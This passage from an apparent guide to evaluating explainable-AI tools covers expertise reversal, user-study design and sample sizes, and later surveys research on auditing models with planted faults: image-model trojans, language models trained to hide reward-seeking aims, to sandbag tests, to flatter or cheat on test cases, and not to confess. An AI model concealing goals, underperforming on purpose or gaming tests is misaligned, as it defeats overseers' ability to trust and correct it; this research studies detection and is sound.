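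*Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) explains this by the limits of working memory. Beginners have no organised knowledge of the task, so without guidance they must search for a solution by trial and error, which takes up most of their attention. Guidance supplies the missing knowledge. Experts already know what to do, and matching the same guidance against their own knowledge takes attention away from the task.

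"Expert" here means someone who can perform a particular kind of task fluently. Kalyuga notes that even a preschool child could be an expert at folding paper. The same person can therefore need help with one part of a display and be hindered by it in another.

Fairly strong evidence from teaching suggests that the right amount of support depends on prior knowledge. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* summarises a 2025 analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, which combined 176 results from 60 studies. With more support, learners with little prior knowledge did about 0.51 standard deviations better, while those with a lot did about 0.43 standard deviations worse. The effect was weaker in languages and the humanities.

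Single experiments do not always show a full reversal. *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) describes a coordinate geometry experiment in which students either studied worked examples or practised solving problems. The worked examples helped the less knowledgeable students and made no significant difference to the others.

The result can also depend on the test. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) reports an experiment with 93 statistics students in which the effect appeared when they had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they had to remember it.

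### Does the effect apply to AI explanations?

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest test with AI explanations. Thirty people built a house in the video game *Minecraft* with a computer-controlled partner that gathered materials. Each person played three times, once without an explanation, once with a short phrase about what the partner was doing, and once with a diagram of the decision rules behind its choices.

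The researchers split the players into 17 experts and 13 novices by how quickly they had built the same house alone. Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with the diagram or no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the tool showed all of the partner's rules, including how the partner guessed what the player was doing, than when it showed only the rules for the partner's actions.

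This looks like expertise reversal, but the evidence is far from conclusive. The groups were small, and the researchers split participants into experts and novices only after seeing that the building times fell into two clusters. Even the novices had at least 20 hours of *Minecraft* experience. "Expert" meant good at the game, so the results don't show whether knowledge of AI has a similar effect.

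The researchers also measured speed, and reading a display takes time. In a separate study by the same team, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it. Only the diagram made them significantly better at predicting what the partner would do next. A display can improve someone's understanding and still slow them down. The delay may matter more to the nurse than to the data scientist, who has time for it.

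Asking the players which version they liked would have misled the designers, because both experts and novices rated the partner with the diagram as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one that explained nothing.

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people play a cooking game with an AI partner that announced its current task in text or speech, or stayed silent. These explanations did not significantly affect performance, though people who received them showed a trend towards faster improvement. Most of the players were experienced gamers, so the study could not properly compare experts with novices.

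*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* concludes that experts usually gain more from explanations than novices do, which conflicts with a simple rule that experts should see less detail.

The two findings may be compatible, because "detail" can mean guidance or facts. A definition of lactate is guidance, and a physician who already knows it only loses time reading it. The patient's lactate level and its effect on the score are facts, which a physician has the knowledge to use better than a novice. Experts may then need less guidance but more facts. No study here separated the two, so designers should treat this as an idea to test. It is still a better starting point than a single control that runs from "beginner" to "expert" and changes both guidance and facts.

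### Choosing a level of detail

A designer can put these methods together in the following order:

1. Take the operator's question from the notes and decide which cases they have to tell apart. For the nurse, these are patients who need a call now and patients who can wait an hour.
2. List the cases that the display must never hide, such as an outdated reading or a type of patient on whom the model often fails. Give each its own group or warning, however rare it is.
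3. Sort the remaining cases into two, four and eight groups. For each version, calculate the average error and the largest error, and discard any version that is dangerously wrong about someone.
4. Choose the version with the fewest groups that still answers the question, and name the groups in words the operator already uses.
5. Put the answer, the warnings and a note of what is missing on the first screen. Put further facts one click away.
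6. Show definitions and instructions to people who need them, based on the short knowledge tests, and let everyone turn them on or off.
7. Build one version with slightly less detail and one with slightly more, and test all three on the same cases. If operators do equally well with two of them, keep the one that takes less time and effort.

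## Testing a tool with operators of different expertise

Testing several versions of the sepsis tool with nurses, physicians and data scientists is the only way for a designer to find out which version suits which group. Such tests are rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and confirmed that 128 of them, or 0.7%, had tested a method with people. The search missed papers that described such tests in unexpected words, so the true share is probably higher, but even ten times as many would be only 7%. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which draws on eleven surveys of the field, also finds that researchers rely mostly on scores they can compute without participants.

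### Cases with known answers

The test needs patient records for which the designer knows the right decision. Several experienced physicians who have not seen the tool could read each record and say what the nurse should have done with the information available at the time. The designer can then drop any case on which the physicians disagree. The patient's outcome is not enough to judge the decision, because a nurse can be right to call the physician about someone who turns out to be well.

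Thirty cases could be divided like this:

| Kind of case | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | The score is right, and the main findings support it |
| The short display omits the deciding fact | 10 | The score relies on an old blood pressure reading, and only the long display gives the time |
| The long display buries the deciding fact | 10 | Both displays show a temperature typed in the wrong unit, but the long one shows it among thirty readings |

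Everyone should also have the patient's ordinary record, as they would on the ward, so they can find a missing fact if they think to look for it. About half the patients of each kind should need a call, so a nurse cannot do well by calling every time.

### Which displays to compare

The basic comparison has four groups. The first works from the patient's record alone. The second also sees a short display with the score and the three findings that contributed most to it. The third sees a long display with all thirty findings and their times. The fourth sees a staged display, which opens with the short version and shows the rest after a click.

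All the groups should judge the same patients, and the three displays should show the same scores. Poursabzi-Sangdeh (2018) did this in the apartment-price experiments in *Design and Empirical Evaluation of Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning*, so that any difference in behaviour would have to come from the presentation.

A test of a tool needs a comparison group that works without it, though this group is easy to leave out. In the cooking game that Fernandes and Sardinha studied, the 14 people who received no explanations scored 125 on average, and the 24 who received text or speech scored 114. The gap could be due to chance, but a study that compared only text with speech would have given no indication that both might be worse than no explanations.

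If there are enough participants, the designer should add a group that sees the score without any explanation. Otherwise the designer can't tell whether a good result came entirely from the score. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked people to judge the fat content of meals. People were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with an AI's answers and 74% with answers and explanations, so most of the improvement came from the answers.

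If a study measures satisfaction, even a baseline without explanations is too easy to beat. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that almost any explanation will please people more than none. In their chess lessons, some learners read empty explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", and others read useful ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". They recommend using empty explanations as the baseline, which is easy to do, though their study is early work.

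The designer should first give everyone the short knowledge tests, then assign displays at random within each level of expertise, so that novices and experts are each divided equally among the displays. The main comparison is best based on one kind of knowledge, such as knowledge of sepsis. Self-ratings would again be a poor substitute for a test. Shymanski and colleagues asked learners to rate themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts at chess, and found no sign that these ratings matched how well they played.

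The analysis should include everyone in the staged group, even people who never click. Those who click are probably more careful to begin with, so comparing only them with the other groups would make the display look more effective than it is.

### What to measure

The main outcome for the nurse is the decision whether to call the physician or wait. Five other outcomes help explain why a display succeeds or fails.

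| Outcome | What the operator does | What the designer records |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the model's score for a patient while the tool hides it | Distance between the prediction and the real score |
| Error detection | Says whether the score looks wrong, and why | Wrong scores noticed, and right scores called wrong |
| Time | Works at normal speed | Seconds per case, for right and wrong decisions |
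| Workload | Fills in the Task Load Index after a set of cases | Each of the six scales, and the total |
| Calibration | Gives the chance, from 50% to 100%, that each decision is right | Average confidence minus the share of right decisions |

If a physician is 85% confident on average and right 70% of the time, they are overconfident by 15 percentage points. Someone who reports 70% confidence for every patient and is right 70% of the time has no such gap, but their confidence doesn't help a colleague tell which decisions to check. The designer should therefore also compare physicians' confidence when they are right with their confidence when they are wrong.

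The simulation task should come after all the decisions, because guessing the model's score could influence what people decide about the patient. The task measures only part of what a data scientist needs to know. In the study by Baer and colleagues, 23 of the people who saw fully sound highlights predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, but only 12 of them could say what the AI was looking for. The others may have learned to use the highlights without understanding the AI, or been unable to put the rule into words. A data scientist should therefore also describe what the model seems to rely on.

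### Why liking, trust and proxy tasks can mislead

A proxy task is an easier task that researchers use in place of the one they care about. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether results from a proxy task also hold for the real task. In their proxy task, 183 people looked at photos of meals and an AI's explanations, and guessed whether the AI would say that fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. In the real task, another 102 people judged the meals themselves, 65 of them with the help of the AI's answers and explanations.

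One style of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Everyone who received explanations saw both styles, in random order. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: average trust, 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: share who preferred this style | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
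| Real task: average trust, 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: share who preferred this style | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A team that used only the proxy task would have concluded that people prefer explanations that show similar meals and perform equally well with both styles. In the real task, people preferred explanations that showed the ingredients and trusted them more, but they caught fewer of the AI's errors with them.

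Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the difference. People guessing the AI's answer have to study the explanation, but people making their own decision can skip it. The ingredients seemed to take more thought, so some people may have just accepted what the AI said. The researchers did not test this directly, but they repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The participants were online workers judging food, so the study is weak evidence about which style would suit a hospital, but it is good evidence that people can prefer one style and perform better with another.

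A simulation task is a proxy for the work of a nurse, who has to make decisions about patients. It is closer to the work of a data scientist, who has to anticipate where the model will fail. The designer should report simulation results for both groups but judge the nurse's display by the nurse's decisions.

Watching people can also change what they do. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud during the real task, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. Interviews are still useful for learning what confuses people, but the designer should keep them separate from the measured test.

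People's ratings of their own understanding are no more reliable than their ratings of trust. Baer and colleagues found that 37% of people shown the least sound highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group predicted its answers correctly only 52.5% of the time, close to chance. Such ratings are still common. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding of charts by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their ratings of trust by 0.26. The gains were larger for people who had seen fewer such charts before, which could mean that the text taught novices something or only that it reassured them. Of the 53 papers that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, 60% measured qualities of the system such as trust, satisfaction or effectiveness, 36% measured understanding or learning, and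 30% measured what people could do.

### How many people the test needs

Before recruiting anyone, the designer has to decide how small a difference the test should detect. Researchers often express that difference in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores vary. If nurses' scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, half a standard deviation is 10 percentage points, or three more correct decisions out of thirty.

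To compare two displays with different people in each group, the formula is:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, meaning that if the displays were equally good, one test in twenty would still report a difference. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so that it would detect a real difference of size d four times out of five. For half a standard deviation:

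2 × 7.84 / 0.25 = 62.7

That makes 63 people per group, or 126 in all. Fernandes and Sardinha's cooking game study had 38 people and found a gap of about half a standard deviation.

This test would show whether one display is better on average. To find out whether the effect of the display depends on expertise, the designer has to compare two differences, one among novices and one among experts. There are now four groups, and chance affects the average of each, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4:

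n per group = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 4 × 7.84 / 0.25 = 125.4

In this formula, d is the difference between the long display's effect on novices and its effect on experts. If the long display helps novices by half a standard deviation and makes no difference to experts, d is 0.5 and the test needs 126 people in each of the four groups, or 504 in all. If it also helps experts, but half as much, d falls to 0.25 and the test needs about 2,000 people in all.

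*Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested a chat assistant that helps people interpret explanations. According to its sample-size calculation, the study needed 53 people in each of six groups to detect a medium-sized effect, and it recruited 320 in total. That was a sensible number for comparing the groups, but 71% of the participants reported less than moderate familiarity with AI. This left only about 15 more knowledgeable people per group, far fewer than the 53 needed to detect an effect of that size among them.

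The formulas also depend on a guess about how much scores will vary. Baer and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 17.3 points and calculated that 50 people per group would be enough to reliably detect a drop of 8.6 points. In the group with fully sound highlights, the actual standard deviation was 23.7 points. With that much variation, the comparison between fully sound and 85% sound highlights could reliably detect only drops of about 10 points or more. A small pilot with both novices and experts would give a better guess.

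With four displays instead of two, the full design would need over a thousand people. Few hospitals could manage that, so the designer should choose one main comparison in advance, such as the short display against the long one, and treat the others as exploratory.

### When experts are scarce

No hospital has 252 sepsis specialists to spare for a test. The most effective remedy is to have each person use both displays, on different patients. Each person then serves as their own comparison, which removes much of the variation between people. The number needed in each expertise group becomes:

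n = 4 × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The new term r is the correlation between a person's scores with the two displays. If r is 0.5, the test needs 63 novices and 63 experts, or 126 people instead of 504. This assumes that everyone judges as many patients with each display as they would have judged with only one, so the sessions take twice as long.

The order and the patients have to vary, or practice and easy cases could favour one display. With two matched sets of cases, A and B, the designer can split both novices and experts evenly among four schedules:

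| Schedule | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short display, set A | Long display, set B |
| 2 | Short display, set B | Long display, set A |
| 3 | Long display, set A | Short display, set B |
| 4 | Long display, set B | Short display, set A |

Even when the order is balanced, people who see the long display first can still remember what it contained when they move on to the short one. A gap of a few weeks between the halves would help. The designer can also check whether the difference between the displays is in the same direction in the first halves alone, when nobody has seen the other display.

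Recruiting more novices is a poor substitute for finding more experts. With 20 experts, 20 novices and an r of 0.5, the smallest difference between the groups' effects that the test could reliably detect is 0.89 standard deviations. With unlimited novices, it would still be 0.63.

A small test can still be informative if the designer reports a confidence interval instead of just whether the effect is significant. With 20 experts, the 95% interval for the effect on their scores extends about 0.47 standard deviations either side of the estimate. If the long display lowers scores by 0.3 standard deviations, the interval runs from a loss of 0.77 to a gain of 0.17. A large benefit for experts is therefore unlikely, but a serious loss remains quite possible, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the "not significant" result that the display is harmless.

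It helps to decide beforehand how large a loss in accuracy would matter. Baer and colleagues chose 10 percentage points, or two more errors in 20. When they lowered the soundness of the highlights from 70% to 55%, accuracy fell by 1.9 points, with an interval from a loss of 7.0 to a gain of 3.2, so they could rule out a loss that mattered. When they lowered soundness from 100% to 85%, accuracy fell by 6.6 points, with an interval from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. Because that interval included losses of more than 10 points, they called the comparison inconclusive, which is more useful to a designer than "no significant difference".

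### Analysing the results

A mixed model can analyse every decision without first averaging them for each person. In the comparison of the short and long displays, it looks like this:

log-odds of a right decision = b₀ + b₁ × long + b₂ × expert + b₃ × long × expert + person + case

"Long" is 1 for the long display and 0 for the short one, and "expert" is 1 for experts and 0 for novices. The effect of the long display is therefore b₁ for novices and b₁ + b₃ for experts. The term b₃, called the interaction, measures how much the effect differs between the two groups.

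The last two terms are random effects. They allow for some people being better than others and some cases being harder, and treat both the people and the cases as samples from larger populations. Without the case term, we could draw conclusions about these thirty patients but few about other patients. Lincroft and colleagues used this kind of model for PatchLens, though their study was too small to answer its main question.

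A display may help with some cases and hurt with others, so the statistical model should let its effect vary from case to case, and also from person to person if everyone uses both conditions. The designer can replace the 0 or 1 for expertise with the score on the knowledge test, which avoids treating someone just below the pass mark as a complete novice. Analysts usually take the logarithm of time, because a few very slow answers would otherwise dominate. The sample-size formulas ignore differences between cases, so they are a starting point. A statistician can get a better figure by simulating results from this model and counting how often the analysis finds the effect.

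Researchers often make the mistake of testing novices and experts separately and comparing the significance of the results. An effect that is significant among novices but not among experts may still be the same size in both groups, so finding out whether the effects differ requires a test of the interaction between expertise and display. *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), a study of online shopping advisors, found that novices seemed to benefit from added explanations, while experts' impressions did not differ significantly between the displays. It recommends one display for everyone. That may be good advice, but the study did not measure mental effort directly, so it doesn't show whether the extra text made experts work harder.

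### An average that hides two effects

Suppose the designer has tested the short and long displays with 126 people in each of the four groups, and people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. These are invented results for the share of right decisions:

| | Short display | Long display | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60% | 70% | +10 (+5 to +15) |
| Experts | 84% | 74% | −10 (−15 to −5) |
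| Everyone | 72% | 72% | 0 (−3.5 to +3.5) |

The long display helps novices and harms experts by the same amount. The two effects differ by 20 points, with an interval from 13 to 27. If a report gave only the bottom row, readers would wrongly conclude that the displays are equally good, and the narrow interval would make that conclusion look firm.

If we ignore the random effects, the model's coefficients would be b₀ = 0.41, b₁ = 0.44, b₂ = 1.25 and b₃ = −1.05. For an expert with the long display, they add up to log-odds of 1.05, or a probability of 74%.

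The next step is to separate the three kinds of case:

| | Novices, short | Novices, long | Experts, short | Experts, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74% | 78% | 94% | 92% |
| The short display omits the deciding fact | 36% | 68% | 64% | 80% |
| The long display buries the deciding fact | 70% | 64% | 94% | 50% |

Experts did better with the long display when it contained a fact that the short one lacked, but much worse when the deciding fact was somewhere among thirty readings. Perhaps they skimmed a chart that looked familiar. Giving them the short display would make the deciding fact easier to find, but they would again miss facts that only the long one contains. It would be better to keep the long display and put a warning about suspicious readings at the top. Because the designer got this idea from the results, it needs a new test with other people and other patients.

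The overall scores also exaggerate the effect the long display would have on the ward, where most cases are ordinary. If 90% of cases were ordinary and each of the other kinds made up 5%, the long display would raise novices' scores by about 5 points and lower experts' by about 3. The designer should report results for each kind of case separately, since a hospital may give the rare kinds more weight than their share of cases.

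### Common faults in published tests

Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined 52 papers on visual tools that help experts understand and improve machine-learning models. All 52 supported their tool with case studies, in which someone makes a discovery using the tool. Only eight measured how well people performed with the tool. About a third described or measured what happened to a model after someone acted on what the tool showed them.

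A case study can show that a tool was useful once, but not that people generally do better with it than without it. Readers also rarely learn how many attempts came before the successful one. Several teams had the same few experts help design a tool and then judge it, and in three papers the authors served as the experts. Many teams used well-known image datasets, where they could confirm patterns that researchers already knew.

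Such tests would be harder to pass by accident if the testers already knew the right answers. Stanford HAI's *Shortcomings of Visualizations for Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2023) describes a scatter plot that helps experts find mislabelled photos of clothes. Hullman warns that this kind of plot can also suggest groups that do not exist in the data. An expert who saw one of these groups might call the tool insightful, and only a check against the data would reveal the mistake.

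The 52 papers were a selection, and many describe new designs, for which a few case studies are a reasonable start. Subramonyam and Hullman object mainly to the broad claims based on those case studies. They ask researchers to report every dataset they used, how long people needed to learn the tool, what confused them, and how much searching it took to find the examples in the paper.

Reviews of user studies find that they often leave out what participants knew. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, found that 88% of 220 papers gave no reason for the number of people they tested, and 68% drew conclusions about "people" or "users" in general. Of 152 papers that tested only lay people, 70% gave no sign of having checked whether participants had a technical background. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information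 Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies. Only 34 reported participants' knowledge of AI, and only 57 reported their knowledge of the subject, so readers of the others can't tell whether a display would suit a novice or an expert.

Neither job titles nor students standing in for the real operators can fill this gap. Suh and colleagues found studies in which college students tested tools meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists, and others with only two or three experts. Some tasks were also far from real use, such as asking people whether they thought a method was explainable.

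Training can unintentionally favour one display. If everyone practises for five minutes, the short display has an advantage because there is less to learn. The long display may catch up if everyone instead practises until they pass a quiz on reading their display, but the hospital would then have to give every new nurse the extra training time. The designer should choose the rule that matches the training the hospital can offer, and report how long people took.

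How a study pays participants can also spoil the test. In their pilot, Shymanski and colleagues paid learners a bonus for each chess puzzle they solved without a mistake, so learners had no reason to keep trying after one mistake. The team then changed the rule so that each mistake cost a fifth of the bonus.

Most tests last less than an hour, but a nurse may use the tool for years. People need time to learn even within a session. In the study by Baer and colleagues, the group with fully sound highlights was reliably better than chance only from the seventh practice curve, so a test with five curves would have missed the benefit. Over weeks, novices may outgrow the definitions that helped them, and experts may stop opening a chart that has never changed their mind. The designer should test the same people again with new patients after a few weeks of ordinary use, and repeat the knowledge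 tests because some novices will have gained expertise.

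## Testing tools on models with known faults

The data scientist in the sepsis example has to find faults in the model itself, often without knowing whether there are any. To test whether a tool helps with this, researchers train a flaw or hidden behaviour into a copy of the model, then ask testers to find it without telling them what it is. They do this because patient records with known answers can't fully test a tool for this use.

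For the sepsis model, the designer could alter the training records so that the model gives low scores to patients who have just come back from surgery. One group of data scientists would use the tool to search for the fault, and another would have only the model and the patient records. The designer would record how many people in each group find the fault and how long they take.

Before the test, the designer has to use data from new patients to check that the model learned the fault. Some copies of the model should have no planted fault, so the designer can count false alarms. The test also needs several kinds of fault, since a tool may reveal one and miss another. Kaur and colleagues similarly planted problems in the census data, but everyone in their study had a tool, so they could not measure how much the tools helped.

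### Planted triggers in image models

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 "trojans" in a network that sorts photos into 1,000 categories. A trojan is a trigger that makes the network give a particular wrong answer, such as "cicada" when a photo contains a fork. Four triggers were ordinary objects like the fork, four were small patches pasted onto the photo, and four changed the style of the whole image, for instance by making it look like jellybeans.

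The researchers tested nine tools that produce images meant to show what drives the network towards a given answer. People used these images to pick the trigger from eight options. They were split into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one tool, and the tenth saw the images from all nine.

Random guessing would give 12.5% correct answers. People using the best single tool got 49% right, and the group with all the tools did slightly better, though that difference could be due to chance. No tool reliably helped people find the style triggers.

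Searching for an unknown fault would be harder. In these tests, the tools were already directed at the wrong answer the trojan produced, and people had a list of possible triggers. An operator without this information would not know to investigate cicadas or consider forks.

A later contest, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), came closer to a real search. It invited researchers to find four secret triggers by any method. Two of the five entries named all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). One of them also beat the 49% record in the multiple-choice test, but style triggers were still hard to find. The people who guessed the secret triggers were specialists, so the contest does not show what other operators could do.

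### The auditing game

A language model's fault can be a hidden aim. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the reward model, a program that grades answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who did not know about the aim then investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Their methods included sparse autoencoders, but four teams are too few to show how much any one method contributed.

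In another game that year, Taylor and colleagues looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests. They could not identify these models from inputs and outputs alone.

Such games show that people can sometimes find a hidden behaviour, but they are hard to repeat. They need skilled auditors, who can't search for the same behaviour again once they know the answer.

### AuditBench: 56 models and an AI investigator

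Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave four models per behaviour and 56 in all.

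The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now more than a year old. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

Three of the tools let the investigator ask the model to continue a piece of plain text, write the user's next message, or continue an answer that the investigator had started. Each of these tools also had an assisted version, in which another language model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all.

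| Tool, in addition to chat | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, assisted | 53.2% |
| Continuing a started answer, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools that read or changed the model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. They helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, where the five internal tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the internal tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average, so a team that had tested only the easier models would have recommended tools that reduce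 success on the harder ones.

Individual tools sometimes made a large difference. In one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features about AI governance, which led the investigator to ask about policy. But the assisted text tool did even better, with 15 successes.

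These success rates don't penalize false alarms, so an investigator who makes nine wrong guesses and one right one still succeeds. An operator who had to follow up all ten guesses would find a tool with this success rate much less useful than one that gave a single correct answer.

### When good evidence does not help the investigator

When the researchers examined the output of some tools directly, they saw signs of the hidden behaviour, but those tools did not help the investigator find it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and describe several causes.

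The investigator often neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs where the unassisted text tool was available, the investigator never used it. The assisted version worked better partly because it generated varied prompts that the investigator did not try on its own.

Other tools distracted the investigator from better methods. When given reports of automated test conversations, the investigator asked the model about a third as many questions of its own. It found one behaviour, a concern for animal welfare that led the model to withhold information, in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. Steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they did not have, so the investigator followed false leads.

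The investigator could also see the evidence but fail to work out what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and never checked for cheating.

People can have the same difficulty, as the philosophy students did with the logit lens, so checking that a readout contains the answer is only a first test. The success rates apply only to this investigator, because a more capable agent might use the tools better.

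### CHIVE: predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their program, CHIVE, runs a language model on prompts taken mostly from real conversations and picks out unexpected answers. An AI investigator then edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs in 30 new answers.

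In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B about code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said the highest was 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names probably caused the error.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. They asked AI predictors how likely each claim was to be true. Some predictors saw only the transcript (the prompt and Gemma's answer). Others could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle that answers questions about activations, or a natural-language autoencoder that describes them in sentences.

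The table gives each predictor's AUC on 1,294 claims. Caruana and colleagues used the same measure for the pneumonia models. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

| What the predictor saw | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
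| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's results, and two made Gemini's significantly worse. The researchers also tried more tool calls, different instructions and a second model, Qwen3-8B, but found no improvement.

The predictors did use the readouts, but these hurt on some claims, which offset the help they gave on others. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a streaming site. Gemma looked up a channel the user had not mentioned, "xqc", after copying the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder described famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. It had leaned towards the right answer when it saw only the transcript.

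The readouts usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but the transcript already showed both. The predictor needed to know whether one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder's readouts stated this link explicitly for only 3 of the 479 true claims that the researchers examined.

CHIVE tests only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and steering because changing the model would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. The finding is therefore not evidence against a tool such as PatchLens, which lets people change activations.

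Reading activations may also be more useful when no simple edit can settle the question. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the study, gives the example of a model that avoids harming someone because it suspects a test but doesn't say so. Checking this by changing the prompt would require a convincing scenario in which the model could do serious harm, which is hard to write. CHIVE does not show whether the tools work in such cases. The post recommends treating causal claims based on the tools' readouts as only suggestive.

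### What this means for human operators

CHIVE did not test people. An AI predictor can read a long transcript in full, while a person may miss an important phrase unless a readout highlights it. So a tool that doesn't help Claude Opus 4.8 could still help a human auditor who has only ten minutes. It could also do a person more harm, because people may accept a fluent description without checking it against the transcript.

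Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This result is another reason to include a comparison group that reads only the transcript, without the tool, because that group might make some of the same discoveries.

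### AI agents and simulated users as substitutes for people

AI agents make it possible to run tests that would be far too large for human teams. AuditBench tried 13 sets of tools on 56 models, 16 times each, for a total of 11,648 investigations. Agents can also start each investigation with no memory of the last one.

Another kind of substitute is a simulated user. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used a separate machine-learning model for each kind of explanation they tested. They gave each model the information a person in a study would receive, trained it on examples with known answers, and tested it on new ones. If a model does badly, the explanation may lack information the task needs.

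The researchers compared simulated users with people on three tasks. The explanations included SHAP and LIME, which approximates the model's behaviour around one case with a simpler model.

| Task | Explanation | Simulated user correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's answer | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Say whether raising an input would raise the prediction | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
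| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Say whether the training data had badly filled gaps | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulated users correctly identified the explanation that helped people most in each task, which varied between tasks. But they scored much higher than people did. A simulated user's score of 100% shows that the explanation contains the answer, but people may still miss it. Each explanation had only 20 human participants in the last two tasks, so small differences between explanations may be due to chance.

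*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared simulated users with professional analysts who check online purchases for fraud. None of the three types of explanation tested significantly improved either group's results. This agreement is encouraging, but both sets of results were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. On individual purchases, the simulated users predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the fraud model's own score did.

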